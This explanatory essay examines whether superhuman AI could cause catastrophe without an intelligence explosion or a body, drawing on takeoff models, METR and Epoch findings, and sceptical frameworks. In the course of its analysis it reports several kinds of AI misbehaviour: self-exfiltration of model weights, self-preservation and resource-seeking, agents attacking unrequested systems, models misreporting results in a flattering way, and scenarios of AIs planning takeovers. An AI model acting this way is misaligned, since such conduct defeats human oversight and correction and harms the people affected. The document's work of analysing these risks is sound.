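# Can a Superhuman AI Be Dangerous Without an Intelligence Explosion or a Body?

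## What the question asks, and the terms it needs

Catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI systems will kill people on a vast scale or end human control of the world. Alan Turing and other founders of computing raised the worry long before there were machines it could apply to. Much of the disagreement since then is about how able an AI would have to be, and what else it would need, to cause a catastrophe. Some people think it would take an intelligence explosion, meaning rapid, self-reinforcing growth in ability as AI builds better AI. Some think it would take robots and other machines under the AI's command. Others think a system of roughly human ability would be enough. Still others expect the harm to come from the work people hand over to AI, without any attack.

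These arguments often conflate serious harm with loss of control. Serious harm, such as a cyberattack that closes hospitals for a month, can still leave people in charge of what happens next. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "loss of control" for cases where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. It separates an active form, in which the systems undermine control, from a passive form, in which people gradually lose control because they rely so heavily on AI. Gradual disempowerment, the loss of human influence through many voluntary transfers of work and decisions, belongs with the passive form. An argument can show that AI could do serious harm without coming close to showing that people would lose control permanently.

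To call a model "superhuman" is to say that it outperforms the best people at some set of mental tasks, and that set has to be stated. Chess programs, for example, have been superhuman at chess for decades. The standard of comparison also rises as people get better tools. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, gives the example of an AI artist that would have been far faster than any human painter in 2015, but might be barely faster than one in late 2022 who could use image generators.

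### What "mere existence" can mean

People sometimes ask whether the mere existence of a superhuman model would be dangerous. The answer depends a good deal on what exists.

A model is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs, and most current models learn how to do so from data. Training adjusts a huge set of numbers called weights, which determine how strongly the parts of the model's network influence one another. A finished model can be stored as a file of these numbers. The weights do nothing until a computer runs them, so on the most literal reading of "mere existence" the model is inert. Any harm would come from a running model, but the file still matters for risk because anyone who obtains a copy and enough computing power can run it, and a developer who publishes weights cannot recall the copies.

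A running model may do nothing except answer questions. Older texts call such a system an oracle. It can affect the world only through people who read its answers and act on them, or through other software that somebody has connected to it.

On the most demanding reading, what exists is an agent, a model that runs in a loop with tools. Software gives the model a task, and the model produces an action, such as a web search or a command. The software carries out the action and returns the result, and the model produces the next action. Bengio and colleagues mention creating files, acting on the Web and delegating work to other agents, all with little or no human oversight. An agent with ordinary internet access has roughly what an office worker has at a desk: a browser, an email account, a place to run code and perhaps a means of payment.

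The same weights can be used in all of these arrangements, so engineers distinguish a model from a system, which is the finished product built around one or more models. ChatGPT, for example, is a system built around models such as GPT-5. The claim "this model is safe" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the system. A developer who tests a chatbot learns less than it may seem about an agent that another company later builds on the same weights.

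None of these arrangements includes a physical end-effector, a device such as a robot arm, drone or vehicle through which a machine acts on matter directly. An agent on the internet can still write to people, who can carry out physical tasks, and send commands to networked machines that belong to someone else. How much it could do by these means is one of the main points in dispute.

### Ability, aim and access

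Most arguments for catastrophe need three conditions to hold at once: the AI must be able to do the damage, something must direct that ability towards harm, and the AI must have a way to affect the world. Bengio and colleagues list the same three conditions for loss of control, which they call sufficient capabilities, harmful propensity and an enabling deployment environment.

A hypothetical case shows why each condition matters. Suppose an electricity company has an AI agent maintain the software in its control rooms. The agent can find flaws that the company's engineers have missed, and its account lets it change settings at live substations. A contractor with a grudge tells it to black out a city in January, and it complies. If the agent lacks the ability, its change fails and sets off an alarm. If nobody gives the order, and the agent has no such aim of its own, it repairs the flaws it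 finds. If the agent can read copies of the software but has no account on the live system, it can only document the flaws, and the contractor still has to find a person or a program that can use them.

The conditions are less separate than they appear in the example. A sufficiently capable agent might steal the account it lacks. Broad access also lowers the ability required, since someone authorized to shut down a substation needs no hacking skill. Even if every condition is met, the result is a blackout, which is serious harm, but the company and the government would still be there to restore power.

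Bengio and colleagues list abilities that could contribute to humans losing control of an AI, including planning and acting towards long-term goals, deceiving people, persuading them, recognising when it is being tested, evading monitoring, and copying itself. Experts do not agree on which combination would be enough, or how strong each ability would have to be.

The harmful aim can come from a person who is malicious or who believes that AI systems ought to be free of human control. It can also come from the AI itself, which is then usually called misaligned, meaning that its aims or habits of action conflict with what its developers or users intend. Bengio and colleagues describe two ways this happens. Developers may reward a stand-in for what they want. For example, training on human feedback made AI systems better at convincing the people who judged their answers, but no better at being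 right. Or the system may draw the wrong lesson from good examples. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place; when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. These experiments show that a system can end up with an aim nobody chose, though they don't involve anything like malice or show that a misaligned system would seek power.

The same paper assesses access by how critical the surrounding systems are, what channels and resources the AI can reach, and what it has permission to do. An agent with access to cloud computing could create new computing resources or copy its own weights elsewhere, which a customer-service chatbot could not do. Grace gives a more general reason for treating access separately from ability. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day for a pot of water, while an average person in a rich country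 today can order drinks from across the ocean. Most of the difference comes from what society has accumulated and what it lets each person use. An AI without legal rights, wages or a position of trust might therefore turn intelligence into power more slowly than its test scores suggest. Being smarter than people does not automatically make an AI more powerful than them, though Grace does not think this settles much and guesses that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing information and coordinating.

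The danger threshold is the lowest level of ability at which an AI could cause a catastrophe, given the world's defences at the time. The threshold changes with those defences, so it isn't a fixed level of intelligence. Stocks of vaccine raise it for an attack with a virus, and a neglected flaw in widely used software lowers it for an attack over a network. The ability doesn't have to be general. Kaj Sotala, who has catalogued routes by which AI could lead to disaster, uses the term crucial capability for a single ability, such as cyberattack, that could let a system cause a catastrophe even if it is far from superhuman overall.

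### How bad a catastrophe

A threshold for danger must also specify what an AI that meets it could do. The most demanding standard is a decisive strategic advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in the 2014 book *Superintelligence* as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. To reach it, an AI would need a takeover pathway, a sequence of feasible steps from its starting position to lasting control over people.

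Sotala thinks that requiring a decisive strategic advantage asks for too much. An AI might destroy most of humanity in an attack that also destroys the AI. It would not have achieved domination, so it would not have had a decisive strategic advantage, but almost everyone would call the result a catastrophe. Sotala instead proposes the term "major strategic advantage", meaning a level of advantages sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. A catastrophic risk here is one that might seriously damage human well-being across the globe and cause ten million or more deaths.

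Ten million people is a little over one in a thousand of those now alive. That many deaths would be enormous, but it is a much lower bar than world domination, and the gap between the two explains many disagreements that seem to be about AI. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, measures arguments about AI against existential catastrophe, which means the early extinction of intelligent life from Earth or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. Citing the philosopher Toby Ord, Thorstad notes that even using every existing nuclear weapon with the intention of killing everyone would probably fall far short of that. It would, however, easily kill more than ten million people. An AI that could bring about a nuclear war, and nothing worse, is therefore well above Sotala's danger threshold but below Thorstad's.

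Unlike extinction or mass death, world domination requires the AI to keep running afterwards. For that it needs electricity, working computers and somebody or something to maintain them. Evidence that an AI could gain a major strategic advantage is therefore not enough to show that it could keep power. Even an AI that could not keep power might still kill ten million people.

### From Good's explosion to Krakovna's reply

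The link between AI danger and runaway self-improvement goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he expected that a good enough machine could design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. He thought the result might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem, and that the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

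The better-known version came six years later. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, which could design still better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The argument is about the growth of machine intelligence and contains no premise about harm. Good began the paper by declaring that human survival depended on building such a machine early.

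Later writers called the transition from roughly human to far superhuman ability a takeoff, and nicknamed the explosive kind "foom". A fast takeoff usually means one that lasts days to months, and a slow one lasts years to decades. According to Thorstad, Bostrom used "fast" only for takeoffs lasting minutes, hours or days, and called those lasting months or years "moderate". Two people who expect the same takeoff may therefore disagree about whether to call it fast.

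Because an intelligence explosion became the standard account of how AI goes wrong, people came to treat doubts about the explosion as doubts about the danger. For example, *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) treats Bostrom's scenario as dependent on an agent that rapidly improves its own predictions by modifying itself, and uses a mathematical model of a reasoning agent to show that self-modification alone has important limits. That result may well be sound for explosions, but it is reassuring about AI in general only if there is no other way for things to go wrong.

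Dietterich (2015), in *How To Create an Intelligence Explosion*, also focused on the explosion but reasoned differently. The paper broke the process into four steps: a system runs experiments, discovers structures that make hard problems tractable, designs new computing devices that exploit them, and grants those devices autonomy and resources so that they can repeat the cycle. Dietterich placed the danger in the last step, so the argument is more about access than intelligence. Dietterich thought engineers could easily limit the devices' autonomy and resources, as they do whenever they test a new device.

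The machine learning researcher Krakovna replied directly to the sceptics the same year, in *Risks From General Artificial Intelligence Without an Intelligence Explosion* (2015). Krakovna considered an explosion relatively likely, but gave six reasons to expect general AI, able to do most tasks that humans can, to threaten human existence even if an explosion were impossible.

Ordinary competition could push AI past human intelligence. Researchers, companies and governments all gain from building the most powerful AI they can as quickly as they can, and nothing suggests that human intelligence is the upper limit.

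Four of the ideas concern an AI's aims. First, sufficiently advanced systems would by default try to preserve themselves, acquire resources and protect their objectives, because these help with almost any goal. Second, systems do what their makers asked for in ways their makers did not want. For example, a program meant to evolve an oscillator circuit instead produced a makeshift radio that picked up a signal from nearby computers. Third, human values are hard to specify, and whatever the specification leaves out may go to an extreme, as with a self-driving car told to reach the airport as fast as possible but not to care about pedestrians. Fourth, an AI that understood human values perfectly might not adopt them, just as people who understand why a taste for sugar evolved still eat sugar when it doesn't serve that purpose.

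The remaining reason is that a general AI with internet access could break into thousands of computers and copy itself onto them. Krakovna expected many researchers to skip the containment precautions against this because they would be inconvenient.

Grace questions two of these reasons, arguing first that a system would seek resources if it consistently maximised one measure of success, but that a system can also pursue a goal more loosely, without seizing every opportunity to advance it. Grace also doubts that learned values would be far from the intended ones, since programs that learn human faces from examples do not leave out the nose. The worry about copying now has some experimental support. Bengio and colleagues cite a laboratory study in which a model, given the opportunity, took the code and weights that the researchers had presented as its own and copied them to new servers.

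Krakovna considered the objection that slower progress would leave time to stay in control, and answered that governments and academia respond slowly and might not keep up with an AI that reached human or superhuman level over months or even years. This answer doesn't require an intelligence explosion, but it still assumes an AI that reaches general ability and probably passes the human level. The six reasons therefore explain a good deal about why an AI's aims might go wrong and why access might be hard to deny, but very little about how much ability a catastrophe needs.

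Thorstad, who thinks an explosion improbable, commends the attempts to argue for existential risk without one, but lists the difficulties they face. If powerful AI emerges slowly, rivals have time to compete and people have time to react, so it is harder to explain how AI would come to dominate. If the threat is further off, the case for acting now weakens, because safety work on today's systems may not apply to later ones. And if the AI lacks the extraordinary powers that an explosion would confer, proponents have to show in detail how ordinary ones, such as hacking, money and social influence, could destroy humanity or permanently curtail its potential. Thorstad does not think it is enough to show that rogue systems might cause financial disasters, manipulate people or misfire weapons, though misfired weapons could meet a standard of ten million deaths.

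## The view that rapid self-improvement is what makes AI catastrophic

An intelligence explosion would remove most of the difficulties Thorstad lists. If an AI went from roughly human to far superhuman ability in a few weeks, rivals and governments would have no time to respond. Anyone arguing that it could end human control would also not have to explain in detail how, because a system that far ahead could presumably find means people cannot foresee.

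An intelligence explosion would also make mistakes harder to correct. Engineers usually make a technology safe by watching it fail and fixing what went wrong, which works only while the failures are survivable. A developer whose AI has slightly wrong aims can retrain it as long as the AI is too weak to prevent that. During an intelligence explosion, the same AI might be easy to switch off in March and impossible to stop by May, which would leave little time to find the fault.

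### The case for a sudden leap

Bostrom's version of Good's argument, as Sebastian Benthall reconstructs it in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, adds a reason why an AI would improve itself. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more intelligence, so an intelligent system will try to increase its own. Computers are also easier to improve than brains. The resulting intelligence explosion gives the system a decisive strategic advantage. Its aims probably do not match human values, and by then nobody can correct them.

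Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), put more weight on the inefficiency of human brains and the even greater inefficiency of human institutions. Because of it, he expected an AI to soon become a far better AI researcher than its makers. In the typical scenario of the early 2010s, a small team builds a program that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent (far better than people at practically every mental task) within days, weeks or perhaps months.

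The blog Astral Codex Ten describes a popular argument for this view, based on evolution. Chimpanzees and early humans were all roughly monkey-like animals, some of which could use sharp sticks. Then came a species that went on to build nuclear weapons and travel to the Moon. If a modest change in brains led to such a large change in power, a modest change in software might do the same. But modern humans lived for a very long time without nuclear weapons or even writing. Much of the difference came from what societies accumulated, as Grace's example of the Stone Age genius illustrates.

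MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) relies more on the differences between computers and brains. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire. The width of the human birth canal limited the evolution of larger brains, but developers can sometimes give an AI ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips. They can also redesign software quickly, and an AI might eventually redesign its own. MIRI concludes that AI is unlikely to stay for long at the level of the best human scientists. Its main historical example is the board game Go, in which programs went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest.

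Go is a favourable example because its rules are fixed and a program can play itself millions of times, learning at once who won. A scientist cannot test a new theory that way. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt points out that in chess and Go, programs took many years to get from the level of weaker human players to that of champions. MIRI's comparison covers only the top of that range. The comparison is good evidence that AI can pass the human level, but much weaker evidence about how long that would take in science or politics.

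Steven Byrnes, who studies how a brain-like AI might work, defended the idea of a sudden leap on different grounds in *Foom & Doom* (2025). Byrnes does not think the leap requires self-improvement, and does not expect it to come from large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, which learn mainly by imitating human text. Humans invented farming, computers and rockets with the same brain design, whose instructions fit in a fairly small genome. Byrnes infers that there is a fairly simple method for working things out, which AI researchers have yet to find.

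A system that used this method would have to build up its understanding from nothing, so most of the research would come before it did anything impressive. Byrnes guesses that getting from there to superintelligence would take between zero and thirty person-years of further research, done within two years at most. Training might need no more than a gaming graphics card, so tens of thousands of groups could do it, and governments would gain little by watching the big data centres. The dangerous transition would already be over by the time such an AI was good enough at research to improve itself.

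Greenblatt replied that a weaker, less efficient version would come first. It would run on large computer clusters, and people would use it to automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming graphics card. Byrnes answered that anyone who expects a slow transition has to say what would slow it down. He sees no plausible obstacle that would allow a system to do impressive work but keep it short of superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of research. The demand is fair, but failing to think of an obstacle is weak evidence that none exists, particularly for an algorithm that nobody has written.

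### When growth speeds up and when it slows

Bostrom described an intelligence explosion with the equation dI/dt = O/R. The rate at which a system's intelligence (I) improves equals the effort applied to improving it (O, which Bostrom calls "optimization power") divided by the difficulty of improving it (R, or "recalcitrance"). At first people supply all the effort. Once the system can contribute, effort grows along with intelligence. If difficulty stays constant, intelligence then grows exponentially, so every doubling takes the same length of time.

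Benthall objects that self-improvement may get harder as an AI becomes more intelligent. Researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first and then have to search longer for each new one. If difficulty rises in proportion to intelligence, it cancels out the extra effort a more intelligent AI can apply, and intelligence grows by roughly the same amount each year. Benthall does not call this objection decisive, and it isn't, because the relation between effort, difficulty and progress doesn't specify how fast difficulty rises.

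Benthall gives reasons to expect limits to self-improvement in prediction, a skill that nearly every other skill depends on. A system can make its calculations more accurate only until they are perfect, and faster only up to the limit of its hardware. It cannot reason its way to better starting assumptions, because those are by definition whatever it believes before it has any evidence. To improve further, it needs better data, which it has to get from the outside world. These limits could lie far above human ability. They also constrain an isolated program that rewrites its own code much more than an AI inside a large company that constantly buys chips and gathers data.

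A simple model shows how much the speed of self-improvement depends on the difficulty of AI research. Let A be an AI's ability at AI research and K the total amount of research done so far, and suppose that A = K^r. The exponent r determines how much further research raises ability. Doubling the research quadruples ability if r is 2, but raises it by only about 41 percent if r is 0.5. Suppose also that the AI does all the research, at a rate equal to A.

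To double A, K has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before it. But the AI works twice as fast after each doubling, so the next one takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last. For r = 2, each doubling needs 1.41 times as much research as the last and takes 0.71 times as long. For r = 0.5, it needs four times as much and takes twice as long. If the first doubling takes a year, the later ones go as follows.

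| r | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Ten doublings in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months | 3 months | about 40 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 0.5 | 12 months | 2 years | 4 years | 8 years | 16 years | 1,023 years |

Ten doublings multiply ability about a thousandfold. Setting r = 1 gives Bostrom's case of constant difficulty, and r = 0.5 gives exactly Benthall's straight line. With r = 2, the time per doubling shrinks so quickly that the formula gives infinite ability after about 41 months, so it must stop applying before then.

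The model also quantifies the worry about mistakes. Suppose r is 2 and developers need six months to notice and repair a new kind of fault. At first, the AI's ability grows by a little over a third in that time. Four doublings later, it grows nearly sixfold in six months, so the system they are repairing no longer resembles the one they tested.

The model leaves out a great deal. In it, people do none of the research, r never changes, ability has no ceiling, and copies of the AI never get in one another's way, as researchers on a crowded project often do. Perhaps the biggest omission is computing power. AI researchers test ideas by training models, which takes chips and time, and a researcher who thinks ten times faster still has to wait for the experiment to finish.

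In 2023 the economic modeller Tom Davidson, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, tried to take some of this into account. He supposed that by the time AI could match human researchers, doubling the efficiency of AI software would take about four million researcher-years. The computers that had trained such an AI could then run some 100 million copies of it, which could achieve that doubling in about a month. Astral Codex Ten's summary places the work in a long debate about takeoff speeds, in which Yudkowsky expects a sudden jump and the researcher Paul Christiano expects smoother growth.

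But if those copies had to wait for long training runs and new chip factories, most would sit idle. Davidson included a bottleneck of about the size economists find in comparable settings. The central forecast was still that AI would go from being able to do 20 percent of jobs, by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and would be significantly superhuman within another year. Growth can therefore be gradual and still leave a government little time to respond.

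The model is also limited as support for the argument about catastrophe, because A measures only ability at AI research. An AI could become a thousand times better at that research while its skill at persuading people or running a power station grew much more slowly.

### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

The argument about self-improvement had no data for most of its history, but now it has some. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI is increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. The essay called on the industry, including Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to slow down. In the same month, the computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026), dismissed talk of self-improvement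 as a trope that futurists have peddled since the 1960s. Newport thinks nobody knows how to build a superintelligence, or whether one is possible, and that simply enlarging language models won't produce one.

The most direct test comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 examining Anthropic. They reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about fifteen employees. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about 1.9 times as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

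The estimate is fragile. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies. METR says the lower figure could mean either that Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models are. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders cannot fully check the reasoning. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too. Even so, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration,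 which leaves AI as a likely cause. Newport's scepticism about superintelligence may still hold, but modest self-improvement is no longer only a rhetorical device. The finding also counts against Byrnes's expectation that language models would remain ordinary research aids, comparable to a search engine.

A doubling of speed doesn't show that an explosion has begun. When AI takes over work that people used to do, research gets faster whatever the value of r. The value of r determines whether the doublings keep getting shorter only when AI does nearly all of the work. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks that Anthropic has already crossed its own safety policy's threshold for "dramatic" acceleration, which is roughly a doubling of the earlier pace plausibly due to AI. Anthropic told investors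 that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra adds that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds, but nobody has measured whether it does.

METR's broader tests of public models show rapid but steadier progress. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) measured time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR's original results showed the horizons of leading models doubling every four months. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The model above gives a constant doubling time when r = 1, but companies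 could produce the same curve by spending more on chips each year, so the curve alone is poor evidence of self-improvement.

The tasks on which models did worse may matter more. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. The research group Epoch AI found a similar pattern in its own data. The three measures that had accelerated were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, so developers can train models by trial and error. A computer can't check the choice of research question in the same way. If that choice remains hard to automate, human judgement could become the bottleneck.

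Owen and Bye (2026), of Epoch AI, tested invention more directly in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* They chose a recent training technique, devised by human researchers, in which an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. They then gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5, neither of which had seen the technique, 3,000 hours of processor time each to invent something comparable without internet access. Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human technique's gain on a generous reading, and 15 percent after Owen and Bye allowed for how much it slowed training. It also seemed to copy older methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

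Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups made the results look better than they were. Newer models that had probably seen the human technique in training still failed to match it fully, which suggests that both having ideas and carrying them out are bottlenecks. The test covered only one invention, and newer models did better than the first two, so it is weak evidence of what AI will be able to do in 2027. It does show that AI could not yet replace the whole research process, even if it had sped up parts of it.

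After METR's assessment, Davidson wrote *Updates from METR report* (2026), which split the feedback loop into three steps: better AI provides more research labour, more labour adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. The assessment made the first step look much stronger than Davidson had thought. For the second step, it ruled out the view that a shortage of computing power would stop extra labour from helping at all, but a shortage could still become a limit later. The third step looked slightly stronger than before. Overall, Davidson judged that full automation of AI research is closer than it had seemed, and that progress might or might not keep accelerating afterwards.

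### Worse with a takeoff, or impossible without one

How fast AI's abilities grow determines how soon it would become dangerous, but not how capable it would have to be to pose a danger. People who argue from an intelligence explosion often conflate the claim that a fast takeoff would make AI more dangerous with the claim that AI would not be catastrophic without one.

The first claim has good support. A faster transition leaves less time to find faults, build defences or agree on rules, and gives the leading developer's system a larger advantage over everyone else's. It also limits how much AI itself could help. In a slow takeoff, people could use each generation of AI to study and check the next. Byrnes expects a sudden leap to rule this out. In Byrnes's view, inventing superintelligence is easier than doing useful safety research, so an AI able to do that research would already be able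 to invent superintelligence.

Acceleration alone does not make AI dangerous, though. A takeoff would still have to produce a system with a harmful aim and enough access to act on it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that the models Anthropic had in July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, but agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

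Establishing the second claim requires showing that AI could not cause a catastrophe if it improved slowly or stopped at about the human level. Bostrom's relation cannot show this, because it contains no term for harm. MIRI's argument doesn't depend on the claim. *The Problem* opens with five key points: AI can exceed human ability, a superintelligence would pursue goals, these would probably be the wrong goals, building it would then be lethally dangerous, and governments could still prevent this. None of these points would become false if superintelligence took thirty years to reach.

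The strongest argument for the second claim is that slow growth would bring warnings, and that companies and governments would act on them. Krakovna had doubts in 2015 about whether they would. Progress could also be too fast for companies and governments without being explosive. Davidson expects the full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times faster even if it never accelerates after that, and thinks society could not handle it. Amodei's second reason for slowing down, which involves no takeoff, was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack.

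The order in which an AI acquires skills also matters. An intelligence explosion requires skill at AI research, while taking power requires skills like strategy, deception and hacking. The researcher Alex Mennen has asked whether an AI might acquire enough of the skills for taking power first, in which case it would be dangerous before any intelligence explosion.

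## The view that danger begins well above human level

Mennen's worry assumes that an AI not far above human ability could acquire the skills to take power. Many sceptics think it could not. An AI might outperform every living scientist and still lose a conflict with humanity, because it would face everyone at once. People own the factories, the power stations and the armies. Until an AI openly rebels, they can examine, retrain or delete it at any time.

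The fullest statement of this view is *The bullseye framework* (2023), by a computational physicist who writes as titotal. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any mental task a person can. Titotal suspected that AGI was "decades away at minimum". That guess is now dated, since within about three years general-purpose models were speeding up research at the companies that build them. The rest of the argument is about what an AGI could do once it existed, so most of it still applies. But faster progress leaves less time for the warnings titotal relies on.

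### Aim and ability

A common argument for catastrophe holds that most of the AGIs people could build would have aims that conflict with human survival, so the one that somebody builds probably will too. Titotal replies that developers shape an AGI towards the behaviour they want and discard the failures, rather than picking one at random.

The argument also leaves out whether an AI that wants to kill or enslave everyone would be able to, and titotal thinks most possible AGIs would not. Human beings are general intelligences too, and none of the roughly eight billion alive could conquer the world. An AI could have both the aim and the ability, the aim alone, the ability alone, or neither.

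| | Cannot defeat humanity | Can defeat humanity |
|---|---|---|
| **Does not want to** | "Flawed tool": accidents and misuse, but humanity survives | "Friendly superman": enormous benefits and some misunderstandings |
| **Wants to** | "Warning shot": it attacks, loses and alerts everyone | Extinction or enslavement |

Titotal expects AI to remain too weak to defeat humanity for a very long time. People could use that time to make AI safe, strengthen their defences or stop building it. A weak AI might also leave humanity alone because it can tell that it would lose.

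The right-hand column sets a very high threshold. An AI that released a virus, killed fifty million people and was then easy to shut down would count as a warning shot, even though that death toll is five times Sotala's threshold of ten million. Titotal accepts that a great deal of death and destruction may come before AI is safe. The framework addresses extinction and lasting loss of control, and it gives much less reassurance about anything less severe.

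### Why an AGI might not be able to win

Every complex program has bugs and every human has mental flaws, so titotal expects AGI to be flawed too. Developers fix the faults that hurt their product and tend to miss the rest. The chess champion Bobby Fischer believed wild conspiracy theories, but they didn't weaken his chess. Nobody trains an AI to conquer the world, so its faults in that area would probably survive. It could try to correct them by experiment, but its flaws would also affect the corrections. An AI certain that the Earth is flat, for example, would meet each new piece of evidence with a more elaborate conspiracy theory. Epoch AI's test of invention gives this some support, since both models reran their experiments until chance produced a flattering score.

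But human conquerors have had plenty of mental flaws. One reader who replied to *The bullseye framework* points out that an AI only has to be better than people in certain respects, not perfect. Companies will also correct faults in several of the relevant skills, because they want AI that can plan projects, find holes in software and persuade customers. And a flaw can cause a disaster. The agent in the electricity company's control room could black out a city because it misunderstood the grid, without any wish to harm anyone.

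Some problems also can't be solved by thinking alone. The Schrödinger equation describes how particles such as electrons behave, but solving it exactly for even a few atoms can take more bytes of memory than there are atoms in the universe. Physicists use approximations instead and test them to find out how accurate they are. Other problems can't be solved because information is missing. For example, nobody can reliably work out a stranger's password on the first try from a record of their chats. Titotal believes that every plan for world domination contains steps like these. In one of Yudkowsky's scenarios, an AI gets proteins mixed in a beaker to make a microscopic factory. Titotal thinks the AI could not model the proteins accurately enough to succeed without a lot of trial and error, which would take time and involve failures that people might notice.

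Dean Ball, who advised the Trump White House on AI, makes a broader version of this argument in his 2026 essay *2023*. He strongly suspects that people will build machines more intelligent than themselves within a decade, but he doubts that such a machine could take over, even if it had that goal and there were no safeguards to stop it.

Ball's main example is a dry planet that is about to get rain. A superintelligence with a map of the planet could not say exactly where every river and lake would be fifty years later, because no calculation could work out their positions faster than the rain would form them. The scientist Stephen Wolfram calls this computational irreducibility, and Ball thinks it can arise in any dealings with a complex system, such as an economy or a living cell. An AI would also have trouble getting some of the knowledge it needed. The chip manufacturer TSMC, for example,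 depends on know-how that nobody has written down and no single employee has, so an AI could not learn it by reading the internet. Taking over the world would require capital, hidden knowledge, success with many unpredictable systems and a way past many human checks. Ball doesn't think any one of these obstacles is decisive, but finds them convincing together.

A reply to Ball, *What if superintelligence is just weak* (2026), objects that an AI need not be all-powerful, only better than its opponents, who live in the same unpredictable world. Another reply to *The bullseye framework* uses the example of a nuclear explosion. Nobody can predict where each atom will end up, but somebody who wants to destroy a city doesn't need to know.

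Unpredictability therefore limits precise plans much more than destructive ones. An AI would have to keep anticipating people's reactions for years to rule permanently, whereas one successful attempt might be enough to cause a pandemic, so Ball's argument is much stronger against lasting AI rule than against mass death. Titotal's point about detection applies to both, because any attacker who has to experiment first risks being caught.

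An AI too weak to win might wait until it is stronger, but Titotal answers that waiting is also dangerous. A more powerful AI with different aims could appear at any time, or the developers could rewrite the AI's goals in their next update. The AI might therefore attack early because its chances will only get worse.

Titotal has modelled a related effect, with a thousand plotting AIs that each estimate how long they need to prepare. They actually need ten years, and their estimates average ten years with a standard deviation of two. But the most overconfident AI attacks first, typically after a little under four years, and puts everyone on guard against the others. With only ten plotters, the first attack typically comes after about seven and a half years, which is still too early.

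The model treats the estimates as independent, but a thousand copies of the same AI would share most of their errors, so they might behave more like a single AI. Titotal also found that if new AIs appear over fifty years, and the preparation they need falls from a hundred years to one, a competent late model attacks while the early ones are still preparing. If the preparation time starts at seventy years instead, the first attack is premature again. The model shows that early attacks are possible, but whether they are likely depends on unknown numbers.

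AIs also might not make the mistake of rebelling too early. To do so, an AI has to be clever enough to want power and plan for it, but not clever enough to see that it will lose. One reader of titotal's essay thinks this range of ability may be very narrow, or may not exist at all for systems built on language models, which have already learned how such stories usually end.

Titotal's remaining reason is that the best AI may be a team of specialists. A champion triathlete would lose a relay race to a team of the world's best swimmer, cyclist and runner. In 2023, ChatGPT could play chess, but any dedicated chess program would easily beat it. If that pattern holds, the most capable systems will consist of specialised programs under a manager that need not be especially clever, and people could replace a rebellious manager without losing much.

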